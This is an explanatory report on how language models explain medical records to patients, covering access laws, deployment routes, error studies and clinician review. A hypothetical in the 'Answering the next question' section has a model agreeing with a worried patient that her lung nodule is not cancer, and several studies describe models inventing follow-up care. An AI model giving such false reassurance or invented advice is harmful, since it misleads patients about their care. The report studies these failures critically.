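# Oversight, transparency and trust when AI explains medical records to patients

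## How AI came to explain medical records to patients

Patients in many countries can read their laboratory results, scan reports and clinical notes online, and more and more of them have a computer program explain them. The program is usually a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can write and answer questions in ordinary language. It uses a source record (the original note, laboratory result, scan report or discharge summary) to produce an AI explanation, a plain-language account for someone without medical training, who may be the patient or a parent or carer reading on the patient's behalf. In some hospitals a clinician checks the explanation first, while elsewhere it goes straight to the patient.

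The use of AI for medical questions is growing quickly, at least in the United States. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found that 29% of adults use AI to answer medical questions, up from 17% two years earlier, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT Health to all adult U.S. users*. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask its chatbot, ChatGPT, about health each week. Its count in January 2026 was 230 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. These figures cover all health questions, so they overstate how many people ask AI about a medical record.

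### The right to read the record

Hospitals and practices keep notes, results and prescriptions in an electronic health record, a database with software for ordering tests and writing notes. A patient portal is the website or app where a provider shows patients their records and messages. Epic, an American company that supplies record software to many large hospitals, makes the MyChart portal, which health systems often rename. Reid Health in Indiana calls it MyReid, and Sutter Health in California calls it My Health Online.

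Under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law of 1996, patients can request copies of their records, and a provider generally has 30 days to respond. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 forbids "information blocking", or practices that interfere with access to electronic health information. Since the federal rules took effect in April 2021, providers have needed one of a short list of exceptions to hold back a finished result. Many health systems responded by releasing results to the patient portal as soon as they are final.

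In the UK, data protection law gives people the right to a copy of their records, normally within a month. Since late 2023, NHS England's contract with general practices has also required them to show patients new entries online, for instance in the NHS App. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation contains a similar one-month right. The EU's European Health Data Space regulation, in force since March 2025, will add a right to immediate electronic access, but this right will not cover scan reports and laboratory results until 2031.

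Fast release means patients may see their results before a doctor can explain them. When a radiologist signs a report on a Friday evening, the patient may be able to read it minutes later, while the doctor who ordered the scan may not see it until Monday. Stanford Health Care has built an AI tool that drafts explanations of test results, and its leaders presented it partly as a way to comply with the Cures Act, according to Applied Radiology's *Stanford Tests AI Tool to Help Clinicians Explain Imaging and Lab Results* (2025).

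### A report written for somebody else

A hypothetical patient, a 58-year-old woman, has a chest CT scan because of a cough that won't go away. On Friday evening she gets a phone notification that the result is ready. The report reads, in part: "6 mm solid nodule in the right upper lobe. No prior imaging available for comparison. Follow-up CT in 6 to 12 months recommended." Her doctor hasn't opened the report yet. She had another chest scan four years ago at a different hospital.

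The radiologist wrote those lines for the doctor and left out what a doctor already knows. A nodule is a small round spot, and most spots of this size turn out to be harmless. The second scan is there to show whether it grows. The remark about prior imaging is useful because an older scan showing the same spot at the same size would be reassuring, but to the patient it probably looks like filler. She sees that she has a lump in her lung and that a doctor wants to look again, and she may conclude that she has cancer. She may also read "recommended" as "optional" and skip the follow-up, a mistake that is harder to notice and possibly worse.

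Medical language is easy to misread. "Unremarkable" is good news, "positive" often isn't, and a lab value flagged as out of range may mean nothing for the person concerned. Nearly a third of US adults have basic or lower health literacy and only 12% are proficient, according to government figures in TechTarget's *Are AI chatbots exposing healthcare's patient engagement limits?*. The 12% appears to come from a 2003 national survey, so it is a rough guide at best. Even a proficient reader would have no particular reason to know what a measurement of 6 mm means in a lung.

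### What the language model does with it

An LLM writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word from the text so far. In training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts well. Developers then train it further on sample answers and human ratings so that it follows instructions. Given the CT report and a request such as "explain this in plain words", the model produces its answer one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the report, the request and the answer so far. This basic procedure doesn't look up nodules in a reference work or compare the finished answer with the report, although a developer can add steps that do both. The answer is often right because the training text contained a great deal of medical writing. But wrong sentences are as fluent as right ones, and researchers have to measure how often they occur.

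### Three routes to the patient

The woman with the nodule could get an explanation that an LLM drafted and her doctor sent. She could ask the portal's AI assistant, which reads her chart and answers by itself. Or she could connect her records to a consumer chatbot that has no tie to her hospital. The same kind of model may write the explanation in all three cases, but the people involved differ a good deal.

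| | Draft that a clinician sends | Portal assistant | Consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Stanford's tool, Epic's Art | Epic's Emmie | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot Health, Amazon's Health AI |
| Who chooses the data | The health system | The health system and Epic, within what the patient can see in the portal | The patient, by connecting accounts |
| Who writes | An LLM, then the clinician | An LLM | An LLM |
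| Who reads it before the patient | The clinician who sends it | Nobody | Nobody |
| Whom the patient can ask | That clinician | The assistant, or a care team that can't see the chat | The chatbot, or her own doctor if she brings the answer along; Amazon also offers its own clinicians |

Stanford's tool works inside the electronic health record, where it drafts comments on laboratory, imaging and pathology results for physicians to send through the portal. It uses pre-release review, meaning that a clinician reads each AI explanation and can edit or reject it before the patient sees it. Stanford ran the tool on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since followed with several newer generations of models.

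Of 244 primary care clinicians who tried the tool at least once, 93 (38%) answered a follow-up survey, Applied Radiology reported. Of these, 72% said explanations improved and 83% expected to keep using the tool, but only 54% thought it was ready for the whole health system. Their main worries were accuracy and completeness. They estimated that it saved about 1.1 minutes per task. Those who replied were probably keener on the tool than those who didn't, and the researchers left patients' views to future work. Some clinicians also wanted the drafts to include context from visit notes. In the invented case, a draft based only on the CT report would not mention the cough, so the doctor would have to add it.

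Memorial Hermann, a health system in Houston, uses Art, a similar feature that Epic builds into its software. As a clinician goes through incoming results, Art drafts a note to the patient, which the clinician can edit and personalise. Memorial Hermann (2026) began a pilot in December 2025 and had sent over 55,000 messages with Art's help by September 2026. It reports 32% fewer follow-up messages about test results when clinicians started from a draft. It did not publish the method behind that figure, and if clinicians use drafts mainly for simple results, some of the difference would have appeared without the drafts. The average saving was nine seconds per comment, far less than Stanford's clinicians felt they had gained. At that rate, all 55,000 messages would save about 140 hours across the whole system.

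Review on this route covers the explanation but not the source record. If a hospital releases results immediately, the woman can still read the raw CT report on Friday and not get her doctor's comment until Monday. Over the weekend, she could ask someone else or an AI tool about it.

**Assistants inside the portal.** Epic released Emmie in August 2025 to help patients navigate MyChart, mainly for appointments and bills. Ask Emmie, a version that can hold a conversation about health, followed in March 2026, according to TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients*. Epic says it can draw on visit notes, laboratory results and past messages, and it asks follow-up questions.

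On 12 May, after a trial with its own employees, Reid Health became the second US health system to switch on Emmie (Reid Health, 2026). At launch Emmie worked only in English, and patients had to turn on "Preview Features" in their account settings to use it. Reid's chief information officer, Muhammad Siddiqui, argued that patients were already arriving with answers from free chatbots, which can sound certain when they are wrong, and that a hospital should offer a tool tied to the patient's chart. Community Health Network in Indianapolis followed in July, according to *Community Health Network launches Epic's Emmie in MyChart* in Becker's Hospital Review. By late 2026 Sutter Health had opened Emmie to all its patients.

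Sutter Health's question-and-answer page for patients, *Emmie*, gives the most exact description of the assistant's limits. Emmie can access only what the patient can see in the portal. A parent or carer with proxy access (permission to open someone else's account) can use it within the same permissions. It can summarise a note or a result, but Sutter says it does not diagnose or give personalised medical advice. It also can't access charts at outside organisations. If the woman were a Sutter patient, it couldn't use the older scan at the other hospital, which is the document most likely to calm her.

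Her doctor wouldn't know about the conversation either, because Sutter keeps the chats out of the legal medical record and tells patients that their provider won't see them. Trevor Berceau, a research and development director at Epic, told TechTarget that this is a deliberate balance. Sharing transcripts could improve appointments, but patients may want to ask about embarrassing symptoms in private. He also said that Emmie is noticeably more accurate and safer when it has the patient's chart, which is plausible, though he gave no figures. Keeping the chats private also means that if Emmie left the woman with the nodule thinking her second scan didn't matter, nobody at the hospital would find out from the chat.

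**Consumer chatbots.** People were pasting test results into ChatGPT well before it had a feature for them. In January 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space for health conversations, which was at first limited to a small group from a waiting list. It receives records from US providers through b.well, which runs a health data network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*. Early users had more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT, so when OpenAI opened the feature to US adults on 23 July, including those with free accounts, it let ChatGPT draw on connected records in any conversation, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Free users got GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users got GPT-5.6 Sol.

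By late 2026 the feature ran on the web, on iPhones and Android phones and in the desktop app, still only in the US. Patients choose which accounts to connect and can add several, so the woman could connect both hospitals if both are supported providers. ChatGPT would then have more information about her nodule than Emmie has. But she would have to think of doing this without any plain statement in her CT report that the old scan is worth finding. Carers are worse off here than in the portal, because OpenAI intends the connection for the user's own records and directs anyone with another person's files to use a separate account or project.

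Patients also have somewhat less control over their data than before. In July ChatGPT asked before it used connected records, unless the user had turned that question off. OpenAI's later help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, lists the default as "Allow low-risk actions", one step beyond "Allow read actions" in the menu, which suggests that the chatbot now reads the records without asking. A user can select a laboratory result and get an explanation without typing a question. ChatGPT may also offer an update when a new record arrives, so an AI explanation could in principle reach the woman before she has opened the report. HIPAA covers providers and insurers and generally doesn't apply to data shared with a chatbot like this one, as Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026).

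OpenAI has competitors, all with launches in early 2026:

- Claude: Anthropic lets US subscribers on its paid Pro and Max plans connect their records, in a beta version at launch, through HealthEx, a start-up that gathers a patient's records in one place, as Fortune's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* (2026) explained.
- Copilot Health: Microsoft started with US adults on a waiting list, in English, and with records from over 50,000 hospitals and other facilities, according to The Decoder's *Copilot Health marks Microsoft's entry into the AI health race*.
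- Health AI: Amazon first offered it to members of One Medical, its chain of clinics, then began extending it to other US customers in March. With the patient's consent it reads her records, and it can pass her to a One Medical clinician by message, by video or in person.

### In the loop and on the loop

Designers of automated systems use two terms for human oversight. A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each output before it takes effect, and a human on the loop if it acts by itself while people monitor it and can step in.

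Stanford's tool and Art have a clinician in the loop, since no draft goes out until someone sends it. The definition doesn't cover how closely that person reads the draft first. Emmie fits the second term loosely at best. Sutter Health reviews patients' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but only after the patient has read the answer, and the care team can't step in because it can't see the chat.

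Clinicians are even further removed from ChatGPT's answers. Physicians tested the health feature before release, and OpenAI can change the model behind it, but normally only the user reads a given answer. Users can decide which records the chatbot may open, but they are in no position to approve the medical content, because they asked for help understanding the report. Tanzeem Choudhury, who leads health innovation at Cornell Tech, said in CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* that users must judge when to go to a clinician and when to distrust the chatbot, and that some, such as people with cognitive impairment, may misunderstand the risks.

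## What goes wrong when a model rewrites a record

An AI explanation can go wrong at several steps. Software selects the parts of the chart that the model will read. The model then puts them into plain words, usually adds background, and may answer the patient's questions. Many mistakes are trivial, such as a clumsy synonym. An error is clinically significant if it could change the patient's understanding of her diagnosis or its severity, or what happens next in her care. A model could make several such errors when explaining the three-line report on the lung nodule.

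### Choosing what the model reads

The typical failure is omitting something the reader needs. An explanation of the nodule report might read: "The scan found a small spot in your right lung. There was no older scan to compare it with." Both sentences are correct, but the woman wouldn't learn that the radiologist wants another scan in 6 to 12 months.

Sometimes a model leaves out a fact because it never received it. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London reviewed summaries that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written for clinicians from the data in a cancer-care app. Some summaries appeared to contain dosing errors. The model turned out to have no access to the medication information the reviewers expected. The authors all work for Careology, which makes the app, and say they have since fixed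 the problem. A patient reading such a summary could not have known whether a drug was missing because the model lacked the data or because a doctor had stopped it.

Models can also leave out more facts when a document is long. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) measured how many facts survived when models rephrased clinical notes. For notes of more than 2,000 words, the share fell as low as 31%. Feeding in the note piece by piece raised that lowest figure to 79%, but a model that sees only one piece may fill gaps with plausible guesses. The nodule report is too short for length to matter much. But if the woman asked a portal assistant to sum up her whole year, the nodule would be one line among thousands and could be left out.

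A model can also faithfully reproduce an error in the record. If the nodule is in the left lung and the radiologist dictated "right", the explanation will place it in the right lung, in clear and friendly language. *RadCoT*, a paper on automated error detection, cites earlier estimates that between 2% and 20% of radiology reports contain an error or discrepancy. Those estimates include everything from typing mistakes to missed findings, so most of these errors probably wouldn't harm anyone.

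A model that explains a record may not notice errors in it. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026), the two models missed such errors when tested without worked examples. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* found that DeepSeek-R1, given detailed instructions for the task, detected 83% to 94% of errors, about as many as radiologists did. Explanation tools are normally instructed to explain, not to proofread, so the poorer result is probably the better guide to what patients get. Proofreading also can't catch a mistake that is consistent throughout a report, such as a nodule in the left lung that every line places in the right.

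Copying is more worrying when AI also writes the source record. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) examined what happens when one model overstates a diagnosis in a note and another reads it. Overall quality scores for the distorted summaries hardly differed from those for neutrally reworded ones, so a hospital that monitored only these scores would probably miss the distortion.

### Putting it into plain words

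Simplifying a record means replacing exact words with ordinary ones, which can change how severe or certain something sounds. "A 6 mm solid nodule" could become "a tiny mark", which sounds insignificant, or "a mass", a word radiologists reserve for spots larger than 3 cm. "Recommended" could become "you may want to consider". A reader in a hurry might accept any of these as a fair translation.

In May 2024, Rust, Frings and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 20 discharge summaries about heart patients in Germany for patients to read (*Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, 2025). A discharge summary is the letter a hospital writes when a patient leaves, with diagnoses, treatment and plans. In one case the model turned a past problem into a present one, and a reviewing physician objected that two vessels "WERE blocked, not ARE blocked". The researchers had removed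 dates to protect privacy, which may have caused the error. Another reviewer thought "a different heartbeat" was too superficial a name for atrial flutter, a rhythm disorder.

A mistake can also turn bad news into good. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 reported a patient's pelvic CT scan as normal when it was not. These summaries were for clinicians, who might have opened the scan report anyway.

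Accurate text can still alarm a patient needlessly. In its text for one of the German patients, GPT-4o wrote that the patient had had a small hole in the heart since birth. The condition, a patent foramen ovale, is generally harmless, and a reviewer pointed out that the sentence could frighten someone who didn't know that. For the woman with the nodule, "doctors need to check whether the growth in your lung is cancer" would have the same effect. It is arguably true, but it leaves out that most spots of this size turn out to be harmless, which a clinician would normally mention at the same time.

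### Adding context

A word-for-word translation doesn't help much if the patient still doesn't know what a nodule is, so a useful explanation has to include information that isn't in the record. But the model draws this information from its training, and the patient can't tell which parts it added.

A model explaining the report can fairly add that most small nodules are harmless. If it told the woman that hers has smooth edges, it would be making that up, which researchers usually call a hallucination, since the radiologist didn't describe the edges. It would be worse to tell her that the nodule hasn't grown since her last scan. The report states that there was no earlier scan to compare, but she did have one, so she might well believe the claim.

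Williams and colleagues measured how often the models of 2023 invented details when summarising records. They picked 100 emergency visits in San Francisco at random and had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 summarise the notes, with instructions not to add anything. Even so, 42% of GPT-4's summaries and 64% of GPT-3.5's contained invented details. In 15 cases GPT-4 filled in words that the researchers had blacked out for privacy, the most common type of invention but one that wouldn't occur in a hospital. The most common type that would occur there was specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged, such as visits to rheumatology and neurology, which GPT-4 described in 11 cases.

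If a model invents follow-up, the patient receives advice that her record does not support, which could harm her. She might chase an appointment that doesn't exist, or read "your doctor will arrange the next scan" and wait for a letter that nobody will send.

Advice can also be sensible in general but wrong for the person. The 20 German letters contained a total of 32 lifestyle recommendations. When Rust and colleagues asked GPT-4o for personalised recommendations from the same letters, it produced 410, of which only 64 were distinct. Every patient got advice on diet, exercise and stress. The reviewing physicians called the advice evidence-based in 88% of their ratings but personalised in only 70%, and one wondered whether the suggested sport suited a patient with Parkinson's disease. The model gave this advice because the researchers requested it, which suggests what a patient would get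 if she asked a chatbot how to live with her result.

### Answering the next question

The first explanation from a portal assistant or consumer chatbot often starts a conversation. The woman might ask, "So it isn't cancer?" The report neither confirms nor rules out cancer, but a model that agrees with her could reply, "That's right, the report shows no sign of cancer." This is defensible in a narrow sense, since the word "cancer" doesn't appear in the report, but it is false reassurance and could lead her to miss the follow-up scan.

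Or she might ask if the scan can wait until after the summer. The answer depends partly on her risk of lung cancer, and she may not think to mention whether she has smoked. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes research in which models did well when researchers tested them alone, but less well with real users. That would make sense if test questions include the relevant facts and worried people leave some out.

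Mistakes in the first explanation can also carry over into later answers. If the first explanation called the nodule "a tiny mark", later answers may build on that description. Most evaluations stop after the first explanation, so they wouldn't catch this.

### How often it happens with scan reports

The largest body of evidence concerns scan reports. In *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2026), Alabed, Anderson and colleagues searched for every study up to November 2025 in which an LLM rewrote radiology reports for patients and people then judged the result. Their meta-analysis, which statistically pools separate studies, covers 38 studies in which 387 lay people and 121 clinicians assessed 12,922 simplified reports. The ratings run from 1 to 5, and the brackets give the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fits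 the data.

| Measure | Result | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Lay readers' own rating of how well they understood | 4.04 for simplified reports, 2.16 for originals | 14 and 11 |
| Accuracy, rated by clinicians | 4.45 (4.27 to 4.63) | 27 |
| Completeness, rated by clinicians | 4.53 (4.30 to 4.76) | 14 |
| Suitability for release to patients, rated by clinicians | 3.93 (3.10 to 4.77) | 3 |
| Agreement that there was no potential for harm, rated by clinicians | 3.79 (3.06 to 4.51) | 6 |
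| Simplified reports with any error | 7.2% (5.1% to 10.0%) | 13 |
| Simplified reports with a clinically significant error | 0.9% (0.6% to 1.5%) | 2 |

Simplified texts were rated much easier to understand. In the studies where people rated both versions, the simplified one scored 2 points higher on average, and it scored higher in every study. Clinicians also thought the texts were accurate (4.45), but rated them lower for suitability for release (3.93). Only 16 clinicians in three studies rated suitability, so the gap may be partly due to chance in which reports they saw. Still, it seems reasonable for a doctor to consider a text accurate and want to check it before a patient reads it.

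"Any error" includes wrong, missing and made-up information. The 7.2% is an estimate that gives small studies more weight than their size alone would. A simple count gives 353 faulty reports out of 7,774, or 4.5%. For clinically significant errors, the count is 38 out of 4,037, which matches the pooled figure of 0.9%. That figure comes from only two studies, so it depends heavily on which reports they used and what their assessors considered significant. The confidence interval doesn't capture that uncertainty.

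Most of the models are old. Of the 38 studies, 35 use OpenAI's GPT models, mostly GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Clinicians rated GPT-4 more accurate than GPT-3.5 (4.77 versus 4.09), so there is some reason to expect newer models to do better than the pooled averages. One study uses later models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, but only two medical professionals assessed its 6,174 simplified reports, which make up nearly half of the total.

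Most of the other studies were small and ran at a single hospital, with a median of 17 lay people and 3 clinicians. Results varied a lot between studies. Alabed and colleagues attribute this to differences in scans, diseases, models and rating methods, and they advise caution with the pooled numbers.

Two further limits matter more for patients. First, lay readers rated their own understanding, and someone who has read a clear but wrong explanation will probably say that she understood it. An explanation that wrongly told the woman her nodule was harmless might score 5. Studies that test comprehension with questions can separate actual understanding from self-rated understanding. Second, none of the studies looked at real-world use, such as patients putting their own reports into a chatbot. The review also excluded studies that dealt only with chatbot conversations, so the 7.2% and 0.9% figures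 leave out errors in follow-up answers.

### Longer records and different judges

Discharge summaries are harder to rewrite than scan reports because they contain more kinds of information. In the German study, GPT-4o rewrote discharge letters in two ways, all at once and section by section, and 12 physicians compared both sets with the originals. The physicians agreed that the letters rewritten all at once were correct in 85% of ratings, complete in 78% and harmless in 83%. For the section-by-section versions, the figures were 80%, 92% and 88%.

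Rewriting the letters section by section seems to have reduced omissions, although with only 20 letters, none of the differences in omissions was statistically significant. Rust and colleagues found missing medication doses only in letters that the model had rewritten all at once. But the section-by-section versions were much longer, with a median of 866 words, compared with 287 in the originals and about 380 in the other rewrites. A patient who has just left hospital may not finish an 866-word letter, and so may not see a dose listed on the last page.

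A larger study from the university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), tested a GPT-4o tool built into Epic's record software. The tool wrote for clinicians, so the study does not cover plain language. It is relevant because patients can often read discharge summaries too, and another model may then explain them.

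Eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries from April 2025 without knowing which summary in each pair was written by a physician and which by the AI tool. Both kinds had a median total score of 14 out of 15. The AI summaries were slightly less complete and more concise, averaging 124 words against 204 for the physicians' summaries.

Twenty of the AI summaries, or 6.8%, scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. Ten of these left out the course of the illness and nine left out the management plan. Both reviewers said they would trust the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI summary in 85.3%. They both rejected nine of the AI summaries and none of the physicians'.

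The Dutch reviewers reported no invented information, but this result isn't directly comparable with the 42% from San Francisco. The San Francisco reviewers checked each summary against the note, while the Dutch reviewers didn't have the full patient record. They could have caught a statement that made no medical sense, but would probably have missed a plausible invention, such as a follow-up visit that nobody had booked. Some of the improvement may still be real, because GPT-4o is a newer model and Epic's instructions discouraged unsupported inferences.

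How good a summary looks also depends on who reads it. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework* (Han, 2026) used notes on 50 children in a heart intensive-care unit in California. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, summarised what had changed between two consecutive days. Ten parents of heart patients and eight paediatric cardiologists rated the summaries from 1 to 4, with two parents and two cardiologists rating each summary.

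Parents rated the summaries' helpfulness between 3.25 and 3.36, depending on the question, while the cardiologists rated their helpfulness to a family at 2.97. The cardiologists also rated accuracy at 3.19 and completeness at 3.04, and on average they saw some need for revision. Han concludes that evaluations by clinicians alone may underestimate the value of such summaries to families. That seems right about helpfulness, since parents are better judges of what helps them. But parents can't easily tell whether a summary has left out a drug, and Han didn't ask them to rate accuracy. They were also reading about other people's children, and a parent worried about their own child may read differently.

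Han also warns that instructions asking for changes may lead a model to report one when the patient is stable. This didn't happen with these very sick children, whose condition did change from day to day, but it might on an ordinary ward. Someone who asks a chatbot "what's new in my results?" runs the same risk.

### What is known about newer models

A simple error rate for a model released in 2026 is hard to find. The closest evidence is a stress test of six older models, the newest from 2025. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) deliberately altered radiology reports and checked whether the plain-language summaries changed accordingly. If the summary stays the same when "mild" is changed to "severe", the model gave that word too little weight.

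The researchers built a list of 247 terms with replacements that change the meaning, and a radiologist checked it. They then changed up to 16 terms in a report, or deleted whole findings. The six models summarised the original and altered versions of 300 reports, and GPT-5 compared the results. GPT-5-mini did best, keeping the unaltered facts intact in about 85% of cases after word swaps and about 95% after deletions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 70% to 76% of cases after word swaps and 88% to 91% after deletions, depending on the instructions.

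Even GPT-5-mini's summaries failed to reflect 23.7% of the swapped anatomical terms, 22.3% of the terms for diagnostic certainty and 21.2% of descriptive words such as "substantial". After word swaps, about 28% to 30% of its summaries included claims the report didn't support, compared with 35% to 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The unsupported claims included follow-up recommendations that the radiologist hadn't made.

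These numbers are not comparable with the 7.2% for ordinary reports. Paschali and colleagues set out to find weak points, and some altered reports made little medical sense, which may have confused the models. A plain-language text can also reasonably leave out a minor anatomical term. The judge was an LLM that agreed only moderately with two radiologists, although the radiologists agreed with each other no better. The test does show that 2025 models could still lose information about severity and certainty, the kind of error that turns "a 6 mm nodule" into "a tiny mark".

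A study's publication date can also mislead, because the models tested may be older. *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* (Xu, Pythoud and colleagues, September 2026) tested six older, small models that a hospital can run on its own computers. Lausanne University Hospital was interested in them because it can't send patient data to outside companies. Two clinicians generally rated the models' patient-friendly versions of 14 discharge letters between "dissatisfied" and "neutral". A hospital with good reasons to keep its data in-house may therefore give patients weaker explanations than they would get from a free chatbot.

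### Why a low error rate doesn't settle safety

For the woman on Friday evening, the comparison that matters is with her own reading of the raw report, which she could easily get wrong. Explanations with a serious error in one case out of a hundred might leave patients as a group much better informed. But the 0.9% figure alone is not enough to judge a tool, even if newer models have improved on it.

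A low average can hide a serious error. Williams and colleagues had an emergency physician score every error in GPT-4's summaries for potential harm, from 0 for none to 7 for death. The mean was 0.57, less than "emotional distress or inconvenience". But GPT-4 wrote in one summary that a patient's vertigo was likely due to a stroke, when the actual diagnosis was a migraine. That error scored 6, for potential severe permanent harm, yet leaving it out would barely change the mean. It came from a passage the researchers had blacked out, so it might not happen with a complete note.

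An average also depends on how many easy cases it includes. Suppose 95 of every 100 scans are normal, and a model explains all of those correctly but makes a serious error in one in five of the abnormal ones. Its overall rate of serious errors is 1%, but the rate for patients with abnormal scans is 20%.

Even a low error rate can produce many errors when a model is widely used. Memorial Hermann's clinicians have sent over 55,000 messages with the help of AI drafts. If 0.9% of the drafts had contained a clinically significant error, that would be about 500 drafts. The true number could be far from this, because the rate comes from scan reports and other models. A clinician was also supposed to read each draft before it went out, though how many errors clinicians catch is a separate question. Chatbots reach many more people without that step, and even a tenth of the rate would mean 900 clinically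 significant errors in a million explanations.

The damage an error does depends on whether the reader can notice it. If the woman also reads the original report, she can find the omitted second scan in its last line and catch an invented comparison with an older scan. She would have to know what 6 mm means in a lung to see that "a tiny mark" understates the nodule. If the radiologist named the wrong lung, the explanation will match the report, and nothing in front of her will show the mistake.

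The patient's reaction also affects whether an error is caught. If the explanation frightens her, she'll probably call the practice on Monday and someone will correct it, though she'll have had a bad weekend. But she has no reason to call if it wrongly reassures her, and the error may only come to light when the nodule has grown.

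## Clinician review before the patient reads

A clinician who reviews the draft before release can correct such an error before the patient sees it. The woman's doctor might notice that the draft calls the nodule "a tiny mark" or leaves out the second scan. Health systems that use Stanford's tool or Epic's Art depend on this review. It protects patients better when clinicians catch more of the errors, but a hospital can afford it only if it doesn't take too long.

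Researchers have studied both mainly on a closely related task, in which a patient sends a question through the portal, an LLM drafts a reply, and a clinician edits and sends it. The findings are useful here because such replies often explain a test result. But a reply may also involve a decision, such as whether the patient should come in today, which probably makes it harder to draft and check than an explanation of a report.

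### From draft to sent message

By the time a draft reaches the clinician's inbox for review, the software has already selected what the model could read. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked at the university hospital in Groningen in 2024. GPT-3.5 Turbo classified each message as general, results, medications or paperwork. GPT-4 then drafted a reply from the message, instructions for that category and selected parts of the chart, such as the patient's age, allergies, medication list and future appointments. Reviewers need to know about this selection to tell whether the model left out information or never received it.

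The clinician then compares the draft with the source record. She needs the record on her screen and enough time to read it, because she can't tell from the draft alone what is missing. The comparison takes seconds for a three-line report, but for a long discharge letter it can take longer than writing a short message from scratch.

How well a clinician can edit the draft depends on how well they know the patient. The patient's own doctor may remember that she had a scan at another hospital and add a sentence asking her to get hold of it. A colleague covering the inbox that week would see a draft that matches the report in every detail and have no reason to change it. He also wouldn't know if someone in her family had died of lung cancer, which would affect how she takes the news.

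Finally, the clinician approves or rejects the draft. In Groningen, clinicians could start from the draft or from a blank reply, and the software didn't let them send the draft straight to the patient. Clinicians can only freely reject a draft if they have time to write a reply themselves. If a hospital buys a drafting tool to save time and fills the time saved with appointments, a clinician who rejects many drafts will fall behind and may well learn to accept those that look good enough.

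### What reviewers miss

Biro and colleagues, a team from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory, tested review in a simulation that appeared in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area went through 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

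- a typo in the name of a drug
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error in the AI-generated drafts. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% of participants found the drafts trustworthy and 75% thought them safe to use.

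Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited a faulty draft and left the error in. So a hospital can't treat an edit as proof that a clinician checked the facts, because the clinician may only have made the greeting warmer or added a line about the next appointment.

The four errors also differ in how a reader could find them. Anyone who reads the draft closely can find the typo. To catch the ketoacidosis, a physician had to go back to the message about the child and think of a diagnosis the draft didn't mention, and only five of the 20 flagged it. The missing follow-up scan in the nodule draft would be similarly easy to overlook because nothing in the text looks wrong.

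The study is small, and real reviewers might do better. The patients were fictitious, so the physicians couldn't draw on what they knew about them, and a mistake would hurt nobody. All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the study doesn't show how many would have missed the blood clot when writing the reply themselves. But 4 of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty, whereas perhaps 1% of simplified scan reports contain a clinically significant error. Biro and colleagues suspect that the many good drafts made the physicians less watchful. If so, a clinician who sees one serious error in a hundred drafts could miss more than two thirds of such errors. A newer model would produce fewer faulty drafts, but they wouldn't obviously be easier to spot.

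Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, 2026), Qazi and colleagues looked for it among 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. In the summer of 2025, the physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as their usual references. The researchers randomly selected half of the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

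About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Those with error-free advice also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often, in 90.5% of cases versus 76.1%. Both groups had over 12 minutes per case, far more than a clinician normally spends on a portal message.

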